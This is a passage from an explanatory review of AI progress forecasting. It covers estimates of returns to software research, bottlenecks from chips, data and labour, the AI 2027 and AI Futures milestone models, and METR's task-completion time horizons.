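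Eth and Davidson applied the method to several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it, so that $r$ is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found suggestive evidence on the same side but thought the data weak and the models misspecified. An earlier survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had given a lower figure for computer chess, where progress is unusually well documented. Tadepalli puts the published estimates side by side with his own:

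| Source | What improved | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running AI, mainly | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

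Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, so the estimates leave open whether progress speeds up or dies away. For many other purposes, an estimate of 1.2 that might really be 0.8 would be quite good.

Chan and colleagues calculate what the higher estimates would imply. They average Ho and Whitfill's central values across three fields, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, halving the computation that training needs. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and after roughly 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. The calculation ignores shortages of chips and data. It also ignores any initial jump in labour, which would speed up progress.

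The $\lambda$ of 1.40 looks suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Jones's theory keeps $\lambda$ at or below 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If we lower $\lambda$ to 1 and keep the same ratio $r$, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, so the conclusion still holds in a milder form. But a $\lambda$ this high may also mean that something other than labour was driving progress. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since it grew very fast over the same years.

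Chan and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, help a lot in large training runs but rather little in small ones. If researchers found such improvements while chips were getting more plentiful every year, anyone using the historical data would credit software with gains that depended on hardware, and $r$ would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing.

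No one knows how much lower, but the most extreme figure comes from work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older architectures with and without particular innovations. Of a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they could attribute only about 2.6-fold to changes that help equally at every scale. Spread over eleven years, that is 9% a year. Dividing it by the growth in staff that Tadepalli uses would put $r$ at about 0.1, and a loop that weak could hardly sustain anything. This estimate is probably too low, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would still have many of them and could keep looking for improvements that work at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found so many improvements that work at large scale because they expected more computing power, and that they would look for other kinds if chips were fixed.

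Other errors could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses researchers in neighbouring fields and at companies that don't publish. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise $r$. Counting researchers may also undervalue better ones, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may never do what one exceptional researcher can.

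### Shortages of chips, data and human labour

All of these estimates treat labour as the only input to research. Redwood Research's rough formula also counts chips for experiments, which could change the result. Suppose that $r$ would be 1.2 if labour and experiment chips increased together. If only labour increases, and its exponent is 0.55, the effective value is $1.2 \times 0.55$, or about 0.66, and the loop no longer accelerates. For labour alone to accelerate the loop with that exponent, $r$ for all inputs together would have to be above about 1.8. If labour and chips are poor substitutes, the exponent would also fall as labour grows, because each extra researcher adds less when thousands are already waiting for the same machines.

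Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. This reply fails if an experiment is informative only when it uses a fixed share of the computation of a full training run, because the company could then run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. However, researchers can already predict the results of some large runs from very small ones, and more research could improve these predictions. Whether experiments must keep growing seems to be the most important open question about the chip bottleneck, and outsiders have almost no data on it.

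Tasks that AI cannot do may be just as much of a constraint. Tadepalli models research as many necessary tasks, where abundant work on one only partly compensates for a shortage on another. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, weighted by the human time they take, and AI labour is unlimited. People then concentrate on the other half. If tasks cannot compensate for each other at all, research output can at most double. With Tadepalli's baseline of moderate substitution, it can rise about sixfold. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limits are 10-fold and about 370-fold. So even if AI can do all but a few tasks, the possible acceleration could be modest or very large, depending on a substitution parameter that nobody has measured in an AI company.

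Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts when AI improves only some of the algorithms. If two processes each take half of the computation and AI reduces one of them to almost no computation, the two together become about twice as efficient, then stop improving until somebody speeds up the other. During the spurt, the data would look like the start of explosive growth.

Data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI companies have partly got around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that a computer confirms as correct. This approach partly suits AI research too, because an AI can test a change and see whether training improves. It is harder to use in biology, where checking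 an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research needs only narrow capabilities, so it could accelerate while progress towards an AI that matches experts in every field continued much as before.

### Tests that do not wait for full automation

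The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ applies once AI does all the research. Two papers from autumn 2026 try to estimate how strong the feedback loop is before that point.

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits software progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work a given number of chips yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, research still has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same limited AI labour over more tasks. A software explosion needs both to improve quickly enough, and each has its own version of $r$, which must be above 1.

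For efficiency, Tadepalli pools several estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a given level of performance and divides the result by the growth in staff, which gives the 1.07 in the table. Capability is harder to estimate because there is no public list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. He instead combines METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger training runs, he gets returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

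When he draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than learning all the other uncertain inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress leads to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

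The capability figure depends heavily on the assumption that METR's 96 tasks resemble the work inside an AI company. If long, ill-defined projects make up more of that work than of the test suite, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which would make an explosion harder, and the possibility of AI with better research taste than any human, which would make one easier.

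Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop as it runs today, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and total research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has come with a gain of about 6.5 ECI points. At these values, the loop can sustain itself only if each additional point raises research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5).

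Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would mean only about 9% more productivity per point. At that rate, the loop is a bit more than half as strong as it needs to be.

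However, that average treats all points as equal, and the authors expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth about 15%, right at the threshold. A smaller, more realistic gain would lower that figure. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over the period as a whole, but weak evidence about whether it was doing so by the end.

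### Revenue, chips and other research

The analysis so far assumes a fixed stock of chips, which is reasonable over a few months. It is a poor assumption over a decade because the slower feedback loops through chip design, revenue and investment have time to take effect. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The estimates are higher for the slower loops, which is plausible because a company can build a second chip factory without first having a new idea.

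*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models several research sectors together. Better technology in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth accelerates if these feedback loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

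Growth can accelerate when software and chips improve together, even if progress in each would slow down on its own. Suppose that 1% better software raises the rate of new software discoveries by 0.8% and the rate of new chip discoveries by 0.3%, and that 1% better chips raise the rate of chip discoveries by 0.8% and the rate of software discoveries by 0.3%. Progress in either technology alone would slow down, because a 1% improvement brings less than 1% more discoveries. But when both are 1% better, discoveries in each rise by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. Even a perfect estimate of $r$ for software alone would wrongly imply a slowdown.

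The paper runs a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When software research is fully automated and only 5% of tasks in other sectors are, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads fast enough. The result shows that modest automation outside software can matter a good deal, but six years is long enough for factors outside the model to change the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues mention local opposition in America, which stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the possibility that the economy cannot pay for ever larger investments. If chips become scarcer than the past trend implies, AI progress could slow even while AI does more of the research.

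A feedback loop does not by itself invalidate a past trend. The trend continues if AI labour grows about as fast as hiring used to expand the research workforce, which requires an $r$ near 1 and no large jump when AI takes over. We have no particular reason to expect both, so growth theory supports widening the range of forecast dates more than it supports moving all of them earlier. Researchers have proposed ways to estimate the missing numbers. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and chips or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

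## How do forecasters build the feedback loop into a series of milestones?

Forecasters have included AI's help with research in a dated series of milestones in two main ways. One is to estimate how long each step would take people without AI's help, then divide by a progress multiplier that rises along the way. The other is to model research as a continuous process and calculate when it reaches each milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the first method for *AI 2027* in April 2025, and their group, the AI Futures Project, replaced it with a continuous model that December.

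### Human-only years

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the distance between milestones in years of human-only, software-only work, with fixed chips and no help from the new AI. They also assumed that the number of researchers stays the same and that no system takes more computation to train than the superhuman coder did. The estimates allow for ideas getting harder to find. Here are their medians, with 80% ranges for the human-only years:

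| Gap | Human-only years | Progress multiplier | Simulated calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5, rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25, rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250, rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The three gaps add up to 118 years of human work. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months later.

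We can check this by hand. Suppose that the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each year of human-equivalent work completed. A gap of $H$ human-only years, during which the multiplier goes from $M_1$ to $M_2$, then takes

$$\frac{H}{\ln(M_2/M_1)}\left(\frac{1}{M_1}-\frac{1}{M_2}\right)$$

calendar years. That comes to 0.40 years for the 4-year gap, 0.30 for the 19-year gap and 0.16 for the 95-year gap, or about ten months altogether. The simulated medians in the table add up to about nine months.

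Medians of separate gaps don't add up exactly, so neither figure is 13 months. Each gap has a small chance of being extremely long, and one long gap is enough to make a run finish late, so the median total time is longer than the sum of the three medians. The chance of very long gaps also makes the overall forecast very wide, with an 80% range for superintelligence from June 2027 to after 2100.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier continuing to rise. The 118 years would take about 24 calendar years if it stayed at 5, and about five if it stopped rising at 25. In the hand calculation, the original four-year gap takes up almost half the calendar time, while the 95-year gap takes up less than a fifth. So even a large error in the 95 years would change the total fairly little if the multiplier passed 250, but a great deal if it didn't.

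Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the longer gaps with a formula that starts from guesses. They assumed that each doubling of all the research done so far makes the AI a better researcher by a fixed factor. They guessed that an AI would match the median researcher at a leading company after about 10 years' worth of research and the best researcher after about 15, which is a 1.5-fold increase in total research. They defined the superintelligent AI researcher as being twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so total research has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34. The difference between 15 and 34 is the 19 years in the table.

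If going from the median researcher to the best took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19. The estimate for the final gap used similar reasoning, plus a guess about how much of an AI's skill at AI research would carry over to everything else.

### Where the multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder by multiplying separate savings. They then tried the same method for a superhuman AI researcher and got 417. They rejected that figure because it "feels too high", and acknowledged that this result is also evidence against the multiplier of 5.

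Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 25 they used instead from surveys. One calculation starts with the company's staff working 30 times faster on the same chips, so that each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. A poll of six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because work at leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Since 22% of 30 is about 7, research would go about 7 times faster. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one, and by a factor below 1 because copies of the same AI share blind spots, which gave a total speedup of 26.

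The other calculation used a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how much faster AI capabilities would improve if the company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast. Answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, and 5 was typical. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the typical answer to convert from overall pace to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 for quality, and got 24.

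Both calculations use the same 2.5, so the agreement between 26 and 24 is less reassuring than it looks. That number came from asking eight friends, all current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5, because real staff are already a mixture of skill levels.

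The figure of 250 also comes from the same survey. Better research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25 between the median and best researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, which gives roughly another factor of ten. For superintelligence, the same reasoning gave a further factor of about 18, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced to 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

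Surveys like these give some evidence about how much labour and talent matter in a human research team, but much weaker evidence about researchers far better than anyone the respondents have worked with. Respondents also contradicted themselves when the questions changed. In the March 2024 survey, their typical answer for the whole speed-up was 5, but their separate estimates for its parts multiplied to 14.

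In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that their forecast relies substantially on intuition because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". Their simulation varied the number of years each step would take humans alone but kept the multipliers fixed, so even its very wide ranges leave out a major source of uncertainty. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whom they also consulted, expected the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to take 0.55 years and the next step to take one year. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected 0.3 years for each.

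### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is the name in computing for the limit that unautomated tasks place on a speed-up. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process goes at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. To reach the multiplier of 2,000, the work that AI can't speed up would have to be less than 0.05% of the total.

Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated this objection and replied that AI can improve one part of research enough to compensate for another part it doesn't speed up. Suppose choosing experiments and carrying them out each take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps only with choosing. If the AI picks experiments that are each five times as informative, progress can be much more than twice as fast, even though carrying them out takes as long as before.

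Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, disagreed in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, written soon after the scenario came out. Newman argued that this approach works when progress is the product of two factors, but that AI development involves many different activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. In the discussion that followed, Newman imagined 200 activities, ten of which AI did no better than people. If those ten made up even 1% of the work, progress could be at most 100 times faster.

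The best answer to Newman was based on how the milestones are defined. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that an AI reaches a milestone only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough. An AI that still needs people for ten of the 200 activities hasn't reached the superhuman researcher milestone. Another reply was that the definition also requires the AI to work 30 times as fast as the best human. It would be that much faster even on activities where its work was no better than a person's, which would raise Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000. The remaining obstacle would be a shortage of chips for experiments.

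Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once an AI reached each milestone, but added that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach. Newman also still had doubts about how quickly AI will learn messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and about whether such large speed-ups are possible with roughly fixed supplies of chips, data and human experts.

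Both sides were partly right, because the definitions rule out unautomated steps after a milestone but move the delay to before it. The definitions also don't specify what happens between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the multiplier rises smoothly from 5 to 25 as AI approaches the superhuman researcher. If a few hard-to-automate tasks kept it at 5 until the end, the work that would take humans four years without AI would take 0.8 calendar years instead of 0.4.

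A commenter on Newman's second post tried to make large multipliers more intuitive by imagining the reverse case, a company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 mediocre researchers, each working 100 times slower. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI, so more, better and faster researchers should speed up progress by a similarly large amount. This argument is weak if labour and chips are poor substitutes, because the slow company is short of labour and would leave most of its chips idle, whereas a company with a vast number of AI researchers is short of chips.

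### A continuous model

The AI Futures Project designed its December 2025 model partly to account for the scarcity of chips and partly to correct a mistake in how *AI 2027* dated the superhuman coder. The earlier calculation assumed that if AI made research twice as fast and stayed at that level, software would improve twice as fast forever. It left out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas and the need for chips to run experiments.

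The new model takes forecasts of chips and human staff as inputs, then repeats the same loop from the present onwards:

1. Work out effective compute, which stands for the capability of the best AI.
2. Use effective compute to work out what share of coding tasks AI can do and how good its research taste is.
3. Combine human and AI coding labour with the chips available for experiments to get the rate at which the company can run experiments.
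4. Multiply that rate by research taste, meaning how much the company learns from each experiment, to get research effort.
5. Use research effort to improve the software, and return to the start with a more capable AI.

If $X$ is the rate of experiments, $T$ is research taste and $A$ is software quality, the growth rate of software quality is

$$g_A = k\,T\,X\,A^{-\beta}.$$

This is Jones's equation with experiments and taste in place of the number of researchers. As before, $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The equation stays the same, but different parts drive progress at different times.

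Until the Automated Coder arrives, AI contributes mostly by raising $X$. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Extra work on one task compensates only slightly for a shortage on another, as in a slightly softened version of Amdahl's law. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns, so having a hundred times as many helps about as much as making the existing ones ten times faster. Experiments need chips too, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only a finite amount. The model's designers were very unsure of this limit, and their 90% range for it runs from a 2-fold to a roughly 200-fold speedup.

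After the Automated Coder arrives, the most important change is in $T$. The model assumes that the best human researchers get 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and a company lets AI choose more of the experiments as it surpasses more of the staff. At first AI replaces only the judgement of the weakest researchers, which helps little. The gain grows as AI approaches and then matches the best researcher, at which point it reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone.

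From then on, AI does all of the research, and further improvements to coding matter less and less because chips for running experiments are scarce. Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

In the model, milestones are points on these curves. An Automated Coder arrives when AI, using 5% of the company's compute, could do as much coding as today's human coders do without AI. A superhuman AI researcher must also match the research taste of the company's best researcher. Progress doesn't jump at either point, and AI speeds up research well before the Automated Coder arrives. Moving a milestone's threshold would change its date but not the forecast of AI progress. This is an advantage over the April 2025 method, where each milestone has its own multiplier, so changing the list of milestones could change the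 speed of later progress.

The December model used METR's time horizon to set the threshold for the Automated Coder, and its dates were very sensitive to how that trend curves. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, which is labour uplift for coding alone. They extrapolate the uplift minus 1, since an AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to May 2028.

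### Why some runs fizzle

The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs. In some runs, AI goes from the superhuman AI researcher milestone to superintelligence in months. In others, progress slows, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets many more chips.

To see why, suppose that coding and compute stay fixed and only taste improves. If taste grows in proportion to $A^m$, the equation becomes

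$$g_A = k'A^{m-\beta}.$$

This equation has the same form as the one for full automation in the simpler theory, with $m$ in place of the returns to labour. Software progress accelerates if $m$ is above $\beta$, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's median settings, $m$ is 0.248 and $\beta$ is 0.315, so software progress slows down. Each doubling of the progress multiplier takes about 20% longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before.

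This adds up to a large difference over several doublings. Suppose a multiplier grows from 25 to 1,600, which is six doublings, and the first doubling takes six months. All six would take about a year and a half if each took 70% as long as the last, but about five years if each took 20% longer than the last.

Taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of the model's runs, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. Progress can continue in the other runs because the company keeps adding chips and coding still helps a little. Even a run that began by accelerating may slow as it approaches the limits of how intelligent an AI can be.

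The new median is less aggressive mainly because the project changed how it estimated the improvement in taste. In *AI 2027*, it worked backwards from its guess about the years between milestones. For the new model, it looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range in a variety of other skills. This is better evidence, but the estimate holds only if research taste resembles those skills and keeps improving at the same rate when AI is far better than any human.

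Until August 2026, the model also left out the training runs that any real takeoff would include, so a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes how Lifland and colleagues added the training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. They also removed the shortcut of treating the current rate of progress as the rate humans would achieve alone. Once AI is helping, that shortcut counts part of its help twice and makes the predicted dates too early.

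The model may still leave out other delays. To allow for steps that have to happen one after another, Halstead gave each run a 25% chance of taking at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which could make its forecast too slow. Mostly for this reason, in December 2025 Lifland put the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, higher than the model's 43%. Forecasters therefore use intuition both to choose the model's inputs and to correct its results.

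### How much depends on the details?

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a version Kwa built with eight. Kwa's version doesn't use the time horizon or a separate variable for research taste, and in it AI never automates quite all of the work. People work on whatever AI can't do, and Amdahl's law applies in full, so if AI does 99% of the tasks, human labour goes 100 times as far.

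That hundredfold gain has a surprisingly small effect on research. Kwa assumed that labour matters much less than compute, with an exponent of about 0.2 at the middle of the range. Raising 100 to that power means AI labour alone would make software research only about 2.6 times faster. Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 would make it almost 13 times faster. Kwa's model still reaches 99% automation in 2032 in the median run, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Much of this comes from growth in computing power.

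A forecast that includes the feedback loop may not put the milestone much earlier than a simple extrapolation does. In Kwa's model, effective compute is growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, with the other inputs at the middle of their ranges, AI would reach 99% automation in late 2031. The full model's median is somewhat later because chips and staff eventually grow more slowly and ideas get harder to find, and AI's help makes up for only part of this slowdown. Without that help, the forecast would be later still. Much of the loop's effect comes after the milestone, and progress in that period could be far faster with superhuman research taste, which Kwa left out.

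The simpler version is useful evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on every part of the AI Futures Model. But the evidence isn't independent, because Kwa took the basic structure from that model and based the inputs on educated guesses from similar models and colleagues. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and put little weight on the exact date.

Kwa thinks it probably isn't feasible to test either model against historical data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Almost all of the data come from a period when the effect the models try to predict was too small to measure.

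### Spacing, relationships, order and meaning

Both methods allow for AI to change the time between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't treat their 118 human-only years as 118 calendar years, and the AI Futures Model calculates this spacing. Critics can still argue that the forecasters got the spacing wrong, but not that they assumed research would continue at a human pace.

These models only partly address the claim that past relationships will stop holding, because forecasters estimate the difficulty of ideas, the value of research taste and the need for chips from data on human research teams or on AIs that were still below the best humans. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR estimate to infer that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had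 put the chance of such a large speedup by then below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, the model's range of outcomes was too narrow even with the feedback loop included.

The models account less for changes in the order of milestones. The AI Futures Model lets coding and research taste improve at different rates, so the gap between the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher can shrink to nothing. But its definition of the superhuman researcher includes being an Automated Coder, so that milestone can't come first. An AI with superb research taste that still needed human programmers would speed up research a lot without reaching either milestone. The model could include this AI's effect on the pace of research, but the list of milestone dates would not show it. The model is weaker on general abilities, because it translates skill at AI research into skill at other jobs only very roughly.

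Even the unit of measurement can change meaning. The progress multiplier compares a company's progress with and without AI, so a company that dismissed staff it no longer needed would raise its multiplier even if its AI didn't improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoided this by basing the comparison on the workforce they projected a leading company would have had without automation. This keeps the multiplier well defined, but makes it a comparison with a company that no longer exists.

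The comparison may stop making sense at high levels of capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI may eventually make discoveries that people would never have made, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. For those discoveries, the human-only time would be infinite, and so would the multiplier. They admit they aren't sure how to handle this. The problem is worst for the 95 years between the superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence, because nobody knows whether human researchers working alone would ever get from one to the other.

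## Can a measured trend be extended through the change?

Models of the research process need many inputs that nobody has measured. A forecaster can avoid most of them by extending a measured trend, most often METR's time horizon. The time-horizon data cover both years when AI gave researchers almost no help and a later period when it helps them a good deal, so they are a natural place to look for a change in the trend.

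### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

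$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a human time $t$, and $s$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the AI's 50% time horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and AIs usually finish several times faster. An AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

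METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates to get a trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the recent speedup comes from the choice of tasks, because the older set gave 165 days since 2023.

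In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continued (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

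### How good are the measurements?

The data on long tasks are weak. *Time Horizon 1.1* used 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated how long the other 26 take. Before the November update, METR described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

With so few hard tasks, small decisions in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

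The slope of the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler redid the analysis with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

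Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through that easy stretch between about 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was in those years. But the easy stretch can't explain the pace since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and going from one hour to a 40-hour week in 21 months takes a doubling about every four months.

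### From a week to a month

Suppose we want to know when AI will complete month-long tasks half the time. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{40}\approx 2.1.$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about seven months and gives a date in summer 2027. At the original seven months per doubling, it takes about 14 months and gives early 2028. The two dates are close because the milestone is only about two doublings away. A year-long task of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away, and the same two rates give mid-2028 and early 2030.

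An error in the starting point also shifts the forecast. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter than measured, every forecast date moves later by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate.

A forecaster also has to decide which stretch of the past to extend. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she raised that to a median of 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the longest measured horizon was around the 80th percentile of her forecast for December, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

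Even a correct date for a month-long horizon would not show what AI could do in an actual job. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and AI did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

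In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the METR trend with data on how AI companies use their own models. He found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, horizons in real work would follow METR's trend about five doublings later, or a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam finds that the ratio is growing, which would mean that horizons in real work double more slowly than METR's and that no fixed delay would correct the forecast.

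### What a trend over time contains

The slope of METR's trend reflects everything that was growing in those years, including computing power, research staff and AI's own contribution to research. Extending the trend assumes that these factors together will keep producing the same slope.

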